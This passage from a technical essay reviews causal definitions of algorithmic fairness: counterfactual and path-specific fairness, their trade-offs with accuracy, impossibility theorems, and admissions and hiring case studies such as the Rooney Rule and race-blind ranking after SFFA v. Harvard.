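Wang and colleagues tested the methods on the UCI Adult data by predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with race and sex as protected attributes. They trained on 32,561 records and tested on 16,282. The figures below are multiplied by 100, so the two effects are in percentage points of predicted probability. A positive number means the predictions favour the advantaged group.

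| Method | Direct preference | Total effect | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 2.5 | 16.2 | 78.6 |
| Unawareness | 0 | 14.8 | 77.3 |
| Averaging the attribute out | 0 | 14.1 | 77.4 |
| Kusner and colleagues' method | −14.8 | 0 | 75.1 |
| Wang and colleagues' correction | −9.1 | 0 | 77.1 |

The −9.1 means that, for two people whose records are otherwise identical, the corrected model gives the member of the disadvantaged group a predicted probability 9.1 percentage points higher on average. The plain model favored the advantaged group by 2.5 points.

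Averaging reduced the total effect only from 16.2 to 14.1, so most of the gap runs through the other variables, such as education and marital status. Closing the gap completely lowered the prediction score by a further 0.3 points. Kusner and colleagues' method lowered the score more because it trains a new predictor on the residuals, whereas Wang and colleagues keep the fitted model and change its inputs. The preference of 9.1 is smaller than the 14.1 it offsets, probably because the predictions are probabilities, and effects on probabilities need not add up.

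The prediction score measures how closely predictions match people's actual incomes. The correction is meant to remove the influence of some causes of those incomes, so some loss of accuracy is intended, and the score cannot show which model is fairer. The people in the Adult data were not applying for anything, so the test provides little evidence about competition for places.

The loss in prediction score varied between datasets. On data from COMPAS, software that scores US defendants for their risk of reoffending, the score fell from 28.0 for the plain model to 25.6 after averaging and 22.7 after the correction. On 1,000 German credit records, it fell only from 64.7 to 64.5 and then 64.3. The plain credit model already favoured the group that Wang and colleagues class as disadvantaged, by 5.4 points directly and 3.9 in total, and the correction cut the direct preference to 1.3. A method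 called affirmative action can therefore reduce a preference for a group if the group already receives more than enough to offset its estimated disadvantage.

### Why one rule cannot meet both criteria

Wang and colleagues state that no decision can satisfy both equal opportunities and affirmative action. The ten-point gap shows why. Under equal opportunities, the decision may depend on the test score but not on the group, so everyone with a score of 65 gets the same decision. Under affirmative action, a disadvantaged applicant with 65 must get the same decision as they would have in the other group, where they would have scored 75. Everyone with 65 must therefore get the same decision as everyone with 75. The same argument links 75 to 85 and 55 to 65, so a rule that never favours a lower score over a higher one must treat all applicants alike.

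The two criteria coincide if the attribute has no effect on the score, because the counterfactual score then equals the real one. A university also meets both if it admits everybody, rejects everybody or gives each applicant the same chance in a lottery. In every other practical case, the selector has to choose between a direct effect of zero and a total effect of zero.

### Correcting some paths and leaving others

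Affirmative action, as Wang and colleagues define it, corrects every variable that the protected attribute influences. Discarding all of those variables is a simpler way to reach counterfactual fairness, but in many applications it leaves almost nothing to select on. Path-specific fairness corrects the attribute's influence only along the paths that someone has judged unfair.

Kusner and colleagues illustrate the path-specific test with the Berkeley admissions. Suppose sex affects both the choice of course and, through discrimination, the admission decision. If the university regards the choice of course as the applicant's own, the test keeps each woman's actual choice and checks whether the decision would change if she were a man. The model may then use the choice of course without correction. If the university regards that choice as a product of unfair pressure, the test also changes the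 course to the one she would have chosen as a man.

Wang and colleagues offer the same option: their program can correct test scores for the effect of sex and leave differences in interests alone. Suppose an employer adds an applicant's test score to twice the years of work experience. The disadvantaged group averages 60 on the test and four years of experience, and the other group averages 70 and six years. An applicant from the disadvantaged group has 65 and three years. Moving the applicant's record to the other group's level gives:

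| Rule | Test score used | Years used | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 65 | 3 | 71 |
| Correct the test only | 75 | 3 | 81 |
| Correct both | 75 | 5 | 85 |
| Discard both | None | None | Same for everybody |

The path-specific test becomes Wang and colleagues' equal-opportunities criterion if the employer permits every indirect path, and counterfactual fairness if the employer permits none. The choice between 81 and 85 therefore depends on whether the gap in experience is fair, which the calculation cannot determine.

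### Does this amount to demographic parity?

Demographic parity means equal rates of favourable decisions across groups, and checking it requires no causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the causal model used in counterfactual fairness adds little. They first prove that a counterfactually fair rule satisfies demographic parity if the background factors U are independent of the protected attribute. U then has the same distribution in both groups, so any rule that uses only U selects both at the same rate.

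Rosenblatt and Witter's second theorem proves the converse for any rule that satisfies demographic parity. The proof defines the background factor as the rule's own output. That output is independent of the group, and changing the group leaves it unchanged, so the rule passes the counterfactual test. They conclude that a designer who is free to choose the causal model can call any rule with equal selection rates counterfactually fair.

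Silva (2024), one of the four people who proposed counterfactual fairness, rejects the second theorem in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. He objects that the constructed U is a mathematical device that need not correspond to anything that shaped the applicant's record. A rule could count as counterfactually fair with such a U and still treat real people differently from how it would have treated them in the other group.

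Silva's counterexample can use the same admissions test. Let both groups have a standard deviation of 10, and let the university rank applicants by their distance from their own group's average. Selection rates are equal, so demographic parity holds. A disadvantaged applicant with 75 is 1.5 standard deviations above the group's average. What would this person have scored in the other group? That depends on how closely people's scores in the two situations go together, which Silva writes as a correlation ρ:

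| ρ | Expected score in the other group | Distance from that group's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | +1.5 standard deviations |
| 0.5 | 77.5 | +0.75 |
| 0 | 70 | 0 |

The rule treats the applicant identically in both situations only if ρ is 1. Nobody takes the test as a member of both groups, so data on scores cannot determine ρ. Silva points out that even an experiment could not distinguish a model in which each person keeps one background factor from a model in which the factor changes with the group.

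Counterfactual fairness does not always produce demographic parity either, because it allows a selector to use a variable that is correlated with the protected attribute but not caused by it. In Zhang and Bareinboim's invented example, the company that hired only graduates passes the counterfactual test for religion because religion affects nothing, yet it hires only non-believers.

Silva is right about the logic, and Rosenblatt and Witter concede part of the point by citing a proof that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once the causal model is fixed. Their practical point still holds in simple cases. With a single test score, an additive equation and no common causes, ranking by U gives the same order as ranking by distance from the group's average.

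Their experiment on the law school data supports this. They compared Kusner and colleagues' methods with two short programs that convert each person's position within their group into the same position in the whole population. The short programs had errors of 0.919 and 0.921, against 0.936 for the hidden-variable method. The residual method had a lower error, 0.908, but its predictions still differed clearly between the groups, because subtracting a group's average does not remove other differences in the distribution, such as its spread.

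The short programs never change the order of people within a group, but Kusner and colleagues' methods can. When Rosenblatt and Witter ran 40 randomly chosen Black men through Kusner and colleagues' methods, their order shifted widely. A rejected applicant could therefore, under those methods, have lost a place to someone from the same group whom the uncorrected model ranked lower. Silva calls the idea of preserving this order potentially interesting, but asks why a fair prediction should follow another predictor's ranking rather than the outcome itself.

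Silva adds that counterfactual fairness covers predictions about individuals and was never meant to allocate scarce places. A university can predict each applicant's first-year grades separately, but each offer leaves one fewer place for the other applicants. When it allocates places, the university may add other aims, such as a minimum intake from poor families, without violating counterfactual fairness in its predictions.

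### Fictitious worlds and real outcomes

All these methods replace the actual world with one that somebody considers fairer. Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) make this explicit in *What Is Fairness?*, which describes a "fictitious, normatively desired" world where protected attributes have no causal effects. Since nobody has data from that world, they propose to approximate it by removing the attributes' effects from real data. They call the result a warped world and would train and evaluate the model there.

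The usual evaluation compares predictions with real records, so the corrected predictions of Wang and colleagues are counted as less accurate when they disagree with real incomes. Evaluation in a warped world changes the records too, so a model that predicts real incomes well may predict the warped ones badly. The loss of accuracy from correction then disappears by definition, and the evaluation's quality depends on how well the warping is done.

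Bothmann and colleagues begin from Aristotle's principle that equals deserve equal treatment and unequals deserve unequal treatment. They list three questions that people rather than software must answer: what makes two people equal for the task, which attributes to protect, and how treatment should rise with merit. They distinguish removing an attribute's effects from preferring people because they have the attribute, and call only the second affirmative action. Under this usage, the ten-point correction is neutral because it restores the merit the applicant would have had without those effects, whereas Wang and colleagues call the same correction affirmative action.

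Disadvantage can continue after an applicant is selected. Silva discusses a student who remains disadvantaged at university and a business owner whose customers are prejudiced, and asks whether a place or a loan helps such applicants. Silva argues that this depends on who bears the consequences of failure. Governments or charities could share a lender's risk, or tax incentives could offset it, and a university could help struggling students transfer to a programme that suits them. Silva also suggests using the uncorrected prediction to screen out extreme cases, then ranking the remaining applicants on the corrected one. Theorists had already proved in 2022 that counterfactual rules can also be wasteful.

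Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, accept that fair predictions address injustice only indirectly, and consider how to choose interventions. In one of their examples, a housing programme can pay for one of two people to move to an area with better transport. Moving would raise the first person's income by $100,000 over ten years and the second's by $150,000, but the second would gain the extra $50,000 only because they belong to a privileged group. A programme that maximizes total income would pay for the second person.

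Kusner and colleagues add a limit on how much anyone may gain from an intervention because of their group. A limit of $50,000 or less rules out giving the subsidy to the second person, so it goes to the first, and society's total gain falls from $150,000 to $100,000. Unlike the earlier causal model, this one is used to predict who will benefit from a resource, and the calculation does not adjust anyone's past record.

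### When the causal model is wrong

The correction formula estimates the attribute's effect as the difference between the groups' average scores. This is valid only if nothing else influences both the attribute and the score. Suppose that six points of a ten-point difference come from living in a poor region. If segregation pushed the group into that region, the six points are an effect of group membership and the correction should include them. If people of every group in the region score lower, and the group is more common there for reasons that predate its members' births, the attribute's own effect is four points. A ten-point correction would then give one resident six points for living in the region and give nothing to a neighbour from the other group with the same disadvantage.

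Counterfactual corrections depend on the causal model's equations as well as the arrows in its diagram. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic argued in 2022 that the method can undervalue exceptional people. Their example is a law school applicant with a disability that halves the time available for study. Someone who reaches the application stage despite this is probably outstanding, but a standard counterfactual would model the same person without the disability as an average applicant.

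Silva replies that if nobody would score lower without the disability, a counterfactually fair predictor can rank a disabled applicant at least as high as another applicant with the same score. The size of the correction still depends on the equation assumed for the disability's effect. Suppose disabled applicants average 40 and others average 60. This gap fits an equation in which the disability subtracts 20 points from each disabled applicant's score, and also one in which it removes a third of the score. For a disabled applicant who scores 60, the first equation gives a corrected score of 80 and the second gives 90.

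Kusner and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that such assumptions generally cannot be tested, even with experimental data, and described their models as provisional conjectures. They pointed to a way to enforce approximate fairness under several competing models at once. Researchers have since tried to measure how much the uncertainty matters.

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, estimate a range for a fairness measure instead of a single number. Their program finds every causal graph that fits the data, and the analyst removes those that contradict what is known about the subject. The program then draws many possible values of the measure under each remaining graph and reports an interval over all of them. On COMPAS, they found that African-American defendants had higher risk scores because of a spurious effect, which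 comes from common causes of race and score. A correction that attributed the whole gap to race would repeat the mistake in the regional example.

Valério et al. (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, repeat the search for a causal graph on many resampled versions of the data and calculate confidence intervals for the fairness results. They applied this method to the Adult data. It allows for errors in the graph but assumes no hidden variables, which is a strong assumption for data that don't record family wealth or discrimination by employers.

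Another way to reduce the uncertainty is to group variables into clusters and learn only the arrows between clusters, as *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) proposes. The paper also replaces counterfactual fairness with interventional fairness, which compares what would happen across a population if somebody set the attribute to different values. This requires no equations for individuals, but it also doesn't guarantee fairness to each individual, because a decision rule can be fair on average and still unfair to some people. In a simulation that violated one of the method's main assumptions about the clusters, its accuracy and fairness stayed close to those of rival methods.

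The uncertainty grows when software has to advise one person. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) is about recourse, or telling a rejected applicant what to change to succeed. Its method fits flexible equations to every causal graph that the data allow and looks for advice that works across them. Advice based on a single graph could lead someone to earn a qualification that makes no difference.

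Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, address a different weakness, which is that comparing one person with one imagined counterpart may give a result that depends on chance. In their example, a bank rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000 and a balance of 7,048. Their causal model implies that as a man she would have had 50,796 and 13,852. They gather real women who resemble her and real men who resemble her counterpart, and compare the bank's decisions for the two groups. A rule can pass the one-to-one comparison because the bank would reject both versions of her, yet still accept many more of the men than of the women. They found such cases even for models that were counterfactually fair, mainly near the cut-off. Comparing groups also provides the confidence intervals that courts often expect.

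Statistics of this kind express uncertainty about the sample, and some also express uncertainty about the graph, but they cannot account for disagreement about which paths are unfair. *Causal Humility* proposes that every audit include a "Causal Card", which lists the assumptions and omissions behind each fairness claim and labels the claim as stable, sensitive to assumptions or unresolved. The paper's card for the Adult data labels the effects of race and sex on income as sensitive to assumptions or unresolved, because none of them appeared in all three graphs. Wang and colleagues' figure of −9.1 comes from the same data and depends on a graph they assumed.

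## What blocking and offsetting cost or gain in theory

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) proved in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that admissions rules that satisfy popular causal definitions of fairness are almost always worse than some other rule the university could have used, even if the causal model is correct. This holds whether the university cares mainly about graduates or mainly about diversity.

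### A cut-off for each group

Their example is a university that sees each applicant's race and test score and has places for half of them. Race influences educational opportunities, and opportunities influence both preparation and the test score, since coaching can raise a score without improving preparation. Preparation and admission both raise the chance of graduating, and a rejected applicant may still graduate from another university. The university values the admission of an applicant with record x at

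u(x) = chance of graduating if admitted + λ (for members of the disadvantaged group only)

λ measures how much the decision maker values diversity, and is zero or more. With λ = 0.25, an applicant from the disadvantaged group with a 50% chance of graduating counts as much as an applicant from outside the group with a 75% chance.

Decision makers may disagree about λ. A policy is strongly dominated if a feasible alternative is better for all of them, which here means more graduates and at least as many students from the disadvantaged group. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that every policy that is not strongly dominated has a cut-off for each group and admits the applicants above it. Suppose a policy admits someone with a 50% chance of graduating and rejects someone from the same group with a 60% chance. Swapping them would raise the expected number of graduates without changing the number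 admitted from the group, so every decision maker would prefer the swap. When no such swaps remain, each group has a cut-off.

An example with a ten-point gap in average test scores shows roughly how large these costs and gains can be. Suppose that 100,000 people apply for 50,000 places and a third of the applicants belong to the disadvantaged group. That group averages 60 on the test and the other group averages 70, both with a standard deviation of 10. The test is accurate, so a score of 65 means a 65% chance of graduating for applicants from either group.

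| Rule | Cut-offs (disadvantaged group, other group) | Admitted from the disadvantaged group | Graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | None | 16,700 | 33,300 |
| Scores alone | 66.8, 66.8 | 8,300 | 37,800 |
| Bonus of ten | 60, 70 | 16,700 | 37,300 |
| Bonus of twelve | 58.7, 70.7 | 18,400 | 37,100 |

The lottery and the ten-point bonus admit the same number of disadvantaged students, but the bonus yields 4,000 more graduates. The twelve-point bonus admits more disadvantaged students than the lottery and also yields more graduates. None of the three rules with cut-offs dominates another, so the choice among them depends on λ. Someone with λ = 0.1 would choose the ten-point bonus, because 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7.

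Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated a pool of the same size, with a third of applicants in the disadvantaged group. Their equations imply average scores of 51 for that group and 60 for the rest. They set λ to 0.25 and found the best policy that satisfied each of five causal definitions of fairness. In every case, another policy produced both more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group. Under two of the definitions, counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness, the university had to give every applicant the same 50% chance of admission.

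### Why the result holds for almost every applicant pool

The simulation is one invented pool, but Nilforoshan and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers nearly all pools that meet these conditions:

- Decision makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within a group. They may disagree about how much to favour a group.
- Every group includes some applicants worth admitting.
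- The value of admitting an applicant varies smoothly across the pool, so no large block of applicants shares exactly the same value.

Under these and some technical conditions, any policy that satisfies one of three fairness definitions is strongly dominated. The first is path-specific fairness, which includes counterfactual fairness. The second is counterfactual equalized odds, which requires equal admission rates across groups, both among applicants who would graduate if admitted and among those who would not. The third is principal fairness, which requires equal rates among applicants who also match on whether they would graduate if rejected.

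The theorem holds for "almost every" pool in the mathematical sense. Exceptions exist, but they are as unlikely as a dart hitting the exact centre of a board. The reason is easiest to see for counterfactual equalized odds. With two groups, an efficient policy has two cut-offs, and because the number of places is fixed, choosing one cut-off determines the other. The university can therefore adjust only one number, but the definition requires two equalities. If it sets the cut-offs to satisfy one equality, the other will hold only by coincidence, and a slight change in the pool would break it. The same argument applies to the ordinary, non-causal version of equalized odds, so the waste does not come from causal reasoning itself.

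The fifth definition, counterfactual predictive parity, requires that the share of rejected applicants who would have graduated be the same in each group. When the outcome is graduation, this is a single equality, so an efficient policy can sometimes satisfy it. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that no efficient policy can do so in one common case, where the distributions of graduation chances have similar shapes in both groups but the disadvantaged group has a lower average.

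### When blocking a path leads to a lottery

Theorem 2 explains why counterfactual fairness reduced the university to a lottery. The definition requires an applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance of the versions of that person who might have existed in the other group. Suppose that any applicant might have had any score in the other group. The proof then takes three steps:

1. Find the applicants with the highest chance of admission, for example disadvantaged applicants who scored 90, and call their chance p.
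2. Their possible versions in the other group must have an average chance of p. None of them can have more than p, so all must have exactly p. Since those versions cover every score, everyone in the other group has a chance of p.
3. Now take any other disadvantaged applicant. All of this person's versions in the other group have a chance of p, so this applicant must have it too.

Everyone therefore has the same chance, whatever their score. Blocking fewer paths does not help. In the simulation, the university still had to hold a lottery when it blocked only the path from race through opportunities directly to the test score and left the path through preparation open.

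Nilforoshan and colleagues also consider a record that includes the applicants' age, which race does not influence. The university could then select by age but would still have to ignore the scores. Some definitions, including Zhang and Bareinboim's, compare groups of applicants instead of people with identical records. Theorem 2 does not apply to these definitions, but Theorem 1 usually does.

### The exception: a constant shift

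The proof fails if changing race would move every score by the same amount c. In the ten-point example, a disadvantaged applicant with 65 would have only one counterpart, at 75. The definition requires treating these two people equally, but it doesn't link 65 to every other score. Any pair of cut-offs ten points apart satisfies it, and the pair that fills 50,000 places is the one for the ten-point bonus in the table.

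This is why Wang, Sridhar and Blei's correction, which assumes that every score shifts by the same amount, does not become a lottery. In the table, the ten-point bonus results in about 430 fewer graduates than selecting on scores alone.

The part of Theorem 1 on path-specific fairness assumes that an applicant's value in one group does not determine their value in the other. This assumption rules out constant shifts, so the theorem does not show that they are rare. Nilforoshan and colleagues argue separately that such shifts are unusual in practice because race affects scores in complex ways.

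In their simulation, a score is 50 plus four points for each unit of opportunity and each unit of preparation, plus the product of the two, plus luck. Belonging to the other group would raise opportunity and preparation by one unit each. Without the product, every score would rise by eight points, and an eight-point bonus would satisfy the definition. With it, the rise is nine points plus the applicant's own opportunity and preparation, which the university cannot see. Any applicant might then have had any score in the other group, so only a lottery satisfies the definition. The same would happen even if the product counted for a thousandth as much, although an eight-point bonus would then give all but a few applicants near the cut-off the same decision in either group. This is a stronger reason to reject exact equality as a requirement than to reject the aim behind it. Kusner and colleagues'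 approximate version of counterfactual fairness would tolerate such small differences.

Luck raises the same problem. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters, 2023) gives an example in which a biased school adds a fixed amount to one group's grades and subtracts it from the other's, and grades also depend on luck. Counterfactual fairness allows a rule that subtracts the bias only if a pupil would have had the same luck in the other group. If the luck would have been different, it allows only a rule that ignores grades, such as a lottery. The choice between the two rules therefore depends on an assumption that, as Silva showed, no experiment could test.

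*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the two versions of a person under a fresh draw of luck, such as whether a noisy neighbour interrupts a pupil's homework. Under its causal model, counterfactual fairness then amounts to demographic parity among people who share the same value of another variable, which is calculated from the record and the attribute. A rule can still favour some values of that variable over others, so it need not be a lottery.

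*Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024) proves that, when each person's counterparts are known, the best fair prediction is the average of the best predictions for the person and for all their counterparts. It also proves that the loss of accuracy depends mainly on how closely the outcome is linked to the group. Suppose that the two groups are the same size and first-year marks equal preparation. If the test is accurate, a disadvantaged student with 65 and a counterpart with 75 both receive a prediction of 70, which is five points off for each. If the test under-measures the disadvantaged group by ten points, both students will earn first-year marks of 75, and the fair prediction of 75 is correct.

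### What the argument takes for granted

Nilforoshan and colleagues let the university set a separate cut-off for each group. Where the law forbids this, it also forbids the ten-point bonus, so the only options left in the table are scores alone and a lottery. Scores alone give 4,400 more graduates, but the lottery admits twice as many disadvantaged students.

The formula for u(x) also counts every admitted student who graduates, including those who would have graduated elsewhere. In the simulation, an applicant with the disadvantaged group's average preparation has a 50% chance of graduating if admitted and 38% if rejected. For a very well-prepared applicant, four units above that average, the chances are 98% and 97%. A university that wanted to increase the total number of graduates, wherever they studied, would prefer the first applicant, while one that wanted the most graduates of its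 own would prefer the second. The theorems hold for both aims, but the two universities would admit different people.

Some critics of preferences think it is wrong to reject an applicant because of race, so they would reject any formula that weighs graduates against diversity, whatever the value of λ. A proof that everyone who accepts such a formula prefers the same policy gives these critics no reason to accept that policy.

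Separate cut-offs do not always favour the disadvantaged group, because a cut-off that corrects for unreliable data can penalize the group with the worse data. In another example by Jørgensen and colleagues, two groups have the same abilities, but one group's grades are a less reliable measure of them. A selector who requires an expected ability of at least 1 would set the cut-off at a grade of 2 for the group with more reliable grades and 3 for the other. About 7.9% of the first group and 4.2% of the second would get in.

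Jørgensen and colleagues agree that fairness belongs in the formula for value, not in a constraint on the policy, but object that Nilforoshan and colleagues leave λ arbitrary. They propose choosing "essential features", which a selector may legitimately use even if they are correlated with race. The value formula is fair if a selector who knew those features would gain nothing by also knowing race. In admissions, if the essential feature is the score on a mathematics test, this condition determines the size of the bonus.

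They simulated 100,000 applicants, a third of them from the minority, with half admitted. The university also saw a score for each applicant's résumé. The condition led to a λ of 0.07:

| | Graduates only | With λ = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 25,670 | 25,573 |
| Minority students admitted | 11,057 | 13,114 |
| Minority graduates | 5,067 | 5,461 |

The university admits 2,057 more minority students and produces 97 fewer graduates. About 19% of those students graduate, compared with 24% of the majority applicants they replace. The minority's share of places rises from 22% to 26%, still below its one-third share of applicants. The method replaces an arbitrary choice of λ with a judgment about which features are essential. If graduation were the essential feature, λ would be zero.

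Enouen, Sun and Liu (2023), in *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference*, keep a fairness test but change its baseline. In the same admissions example, a policy passes their "no-worse-off" test if it does not worsen the disparity in graduation rates that would exist if the college admitted nobody. Many efficient policies pass, so the college can satisfy the test and still choose among values of λ. However, the baseline includes the effects of unequal schooling, so a policy that leaves them untouched can also pass.

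*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) shows that at most one policy can make both the decision and the outcome counterfactually fair. No such policy exists if membership of the same group would give a person the better outcome both with and without the treatment. This is the case in the admissions simulation. If admitted, an applicant with the disadvantaged group's average preparation would have a 50% chance of graduating as a member of that group and 73% as a member of the other. If rejected, the chances would be 38% and 62%. No way of distributing places can therefore close the gap.

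### The accuracy cost of each path

A designer who would lose too much accuracy by blocking every path may want to know which paths can be blocked with little loss. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, measure the loss for each path as the increase in prediction error when it is removed. They train one predictor without constraints and others that remove the direct, indirect or spurious effect of the protected attribute, or several at once. Each constrained predictor must keep the remaining effects as large as they are in the real outcomes.

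The accuracy lost by removing an effect depends on the order of removal, because different paths may carry some of the same information. Three effects can be removed in six possible orders, so Plečko and Bareinboim average over them. They also measure how much each removal narrows the gap between groups and divide that amount by the loss of accuracy.

On US census data from 2018, they predicted salaries, with sex as the protected attribute. Removing the indirect effect, which runs through education, family status and type of work, cost the most accuracy. Removing either the direct or the indirect effect narrowed the gap substantially, and the direct effect gave the largest reduction for its price. On the COMPAS data, where race was the protected attribute, the direct effect cost almost nothing to remove:

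| Effect removed | Loss in ranking accuracy | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | About 12% | 5% |
| Spurious | 6% | 3% |

Removing the spurious effect therefore reduced disparity slightly more for the accuracy lost. Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that causal fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension, and attribute earlier findings of no tension to different measures of fairness. As in Wang and colleagues' tests, some of the lost accuracy is intended if bias shaped the recorded outcomes.

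Even when blocking a path makes the score only slightly less accurate, the gap in decisions can be large. *Mind the Gap* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) gives the example of an employer that has hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants. A model that knows only the applicant's sex gives women a score of 0.49 and men 0.51. If the employer accepts everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires all the men and none of the women. The cut-off turns an accurately predicted gap of two percentage points into a gap of 100. A designer who blocks a path in the score therefore has to check the decisions as well.

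### When reserving a place raises quality

So far, the university has known each applicant's true chances of graduating, so any preference beyond the best prediction reduces the number of graduates. But if an employer undervalues one group, a preference may correct the mistake. *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out when it does by studying the Rooney Rule, which the US National Football League adopted in 2002 and which requires teams to interview at least one minority candidate for each head coach job.

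In their model, a committee picks finalists to maximize their total potential. It judges majority candidates correctly but unintentionally divides each minority candidate's potential by β. Potential has the same distribution in both groups and follows a power law, in which a few people are far better than the rest. The chance that someone's potential is at least t is t^−(1+δ). With δ = 1, a quarter of candidates reach 2 and one in a hundred reaches 10.

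Consider two finalists and a committee so biased that it ranks every majority candidate above every minority candidate. Without the rule, it picks the two best majority candidates. With the rule, it replaces the second of them with the best minority candidate. If there are α minority applicants for each majority applicant, the swap raises average quality when

α > (δ/(1+δ))^(1+δ)

For δ = 1, the right-hand side is 0.25. Among 100 majority applicants, the best has an average potential of 17.7 and the second-best 8.9. The best of 36 minority applicants averages 10.7, so reserving a place for a minority applicant adds 1.8 points. With only 16 minority applicants, the best averages 7.1, and reserving a place loses 1.7 points.

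A less biased committee picks strong minority candidates by itself, and the rule then changes its choice mainly when the minority candidate is weaker. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem gives an exact condition for this case, which shows how large β must be for the rule to help:

| Minority applicants per 100 majority applicants | Average potential of the best one | Rule raises average quality if β exceeds |
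|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.1 | Never |
| 25 | 8.9 | Never |
| 36 | 10.7 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 12.6 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 17.7 | 1.9 |

Even with equal numbers of applicants, the rule helps only if the committee rates minority candidates at little more than half their true potential or less. These thresholds apply only to two finalists and δ = 1. If the rule helps with two finalists, it also helps with three. If potential has an upper limit and the groups are equally large, the rule helps under almost any undervaluation when the pool is big enough.

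A reserved place can improve selection on average even when most individual swaps make it worse. With 36 minority applicants and the most biased committee, the reserved place goes to someone better than the displaced finalist only 46% of the time. The average still rises because the gains are larger, on average, than the losses. A manager who judged the rule by counting good and bad swaps could wrongly conclude that it had failed.

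β is the hardest number to find. Kleinberg and Raghavan show how to estimate it from past hiring, but a single appointment can change whether the rule is predicted to raise or lower average quality. Suppose a firm hires one person a year and has 50 minority applicants for every 100 majority applicants, again with δ = 1. An unbiased firm would hire about seven minority candidates in 20 years. If the firm hired two, the estimate of β is 2.1, and the rule would lower average quality. If it hired one, the estimate is 3.1, and the rule would raise it.

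The estimate also assumes that the two groups have equal potential. If past injustice left the minority less prepared, the formula would attribute the whole shortfall in hiring to the committee's bias. Kleinberg and Raghavan assumed equal distributions partly because they think real differences between groups are often small compared with the bias. The committee's hiring record cannot confirm this, but the later performance of the people it interviewed or hired might. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias in the Long Term* (2020) extends the model to several reserved places and to a committee that revises its opinions as it sees how minority candidates perform.

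## Tests of corrective scoring in admissions, hiring and lending

The losses and gains calculated so far are for hypothetical applicants. Tests on real applications and advertisements have found effects ranging from a negligible loss to a large gain. The results vary partly because the applicants differed and partly because the studies compared the preference with different baselines.

### A university ranking with race removed

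Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024), in *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*, used 59,833 applications to one highly selective, engineering-focused US university. The university's staff read every file, but the class may be full before they reach the last one, so the order matters. Staff used to start with the applicants who had the best test scores, but switched to a machine-generated score when the university made test scores optional from the 2020–21 admissions cycle. The Supreme Court's June 2023 decision in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* ended race-conscious admissions, and models of this kind could no longer use race.

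Lee's team built a similar model to predict whether the university would admit an applicant. They trained it on 44,293 applications from the first three cycles and tested it on the 15,540 from the fourth. The fifth of applicants with the highest predicted chance of admission form the top pool, which staff would read first. The team then retrained the model without the 12 inputs that describe race and ethnicity, without the one for intended major, or without all 29 that applicants cannot control, such as race, sex, socioeconomic status and type of school.

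| Inputs | Underrepresented minorities in top pool | Low-income | First in family at college | Average test percentile | Actually admitted or waitlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 31% | 27% | 97.0 | 47% |
| Without major | 52% | 32% | 29% | Little change | 46% |
| Without race | 20% | 26% | 26% | 97.8 | 49% |
| Without anything uncontrollable | 15% | 16% | 11% | Similar to "without race" | 46% |

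This model learned its preference for underrepresented minorities from past decisions, not from an explicit bonus. In those decisions, they made up 16% of the applicants and 51% of the people admitted. In graph terms, the full model has a reversed edge, and taking race out deletes it. The model in the last row also omits paths that run through family background. Minority applicants' share then fell again, apparently because those paths had been helping them, so blocking a path does not always favour the disadvantaged group.

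The model learned a large preference for underrepresented minority applicants. The shares in the table imply that the full model put about 65% of them in the top pool, compared with 11% of everyone else. Without race, it put in about 25% and 19%. Zhang and Bareinboim would call a preference reverse discrimination if it exceeds the gap that would remain without it, and here the ranking without race leaves underrepresented minority applicants with no disadvantage to offset. But the model without race was trained on the same past decisions, so it may use substitutes for race, and its ranking is a poor guide to the gap in preparation.

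Removing race raised the pool's average test score by a small but statistically clear amount, roughly the difference between 1480 and 1490 on the SAT. Since the minority share fell by 33 percentage points, at least a third of the pool changed. If exactly a third changed, and the applicants who entered and left the pool submitted scores equally often, those who entered scored about 30 SAT points higher on average than those they replaced. The other measure of merit, the share of the pool whom the university admitted or waitlisted, partly reflects the old preference. Lee and colleagues included waitlisted applicants to weaken that link, since admitted and waitlisted applicants together were 21% minority, close to the minority share of all applicants.

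Lee and colleagues also retrained each model on 1,000 random resamples of the data to see how much an applicant's ranking depended on chance. Only 9% of applicants landed in the top pool almost every time, although the pool holds 20%, so more than half the pool in any single run consisted of people whom a slightly different sample would have left out. When race was removed, the share consistently in the top pool fell to 5%, and the share with unstable results rose from 31% to 42%. Lee and colleagues expect complaints about rejected high scorers to continue after the ruling, because there are few places and the ranking is noisy. That is a fair prediction, but it does not address the objection that using race is wrong in itself.

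The study covers one university and only its regular admissions round. It predicts the order in which applications are read, not who is admitted, and it assumes that staff would delete the race inputs and change nothing else. Actual enrolment after the ruling depends on how universities and applicants responded.

### What a race-blind prediction misses

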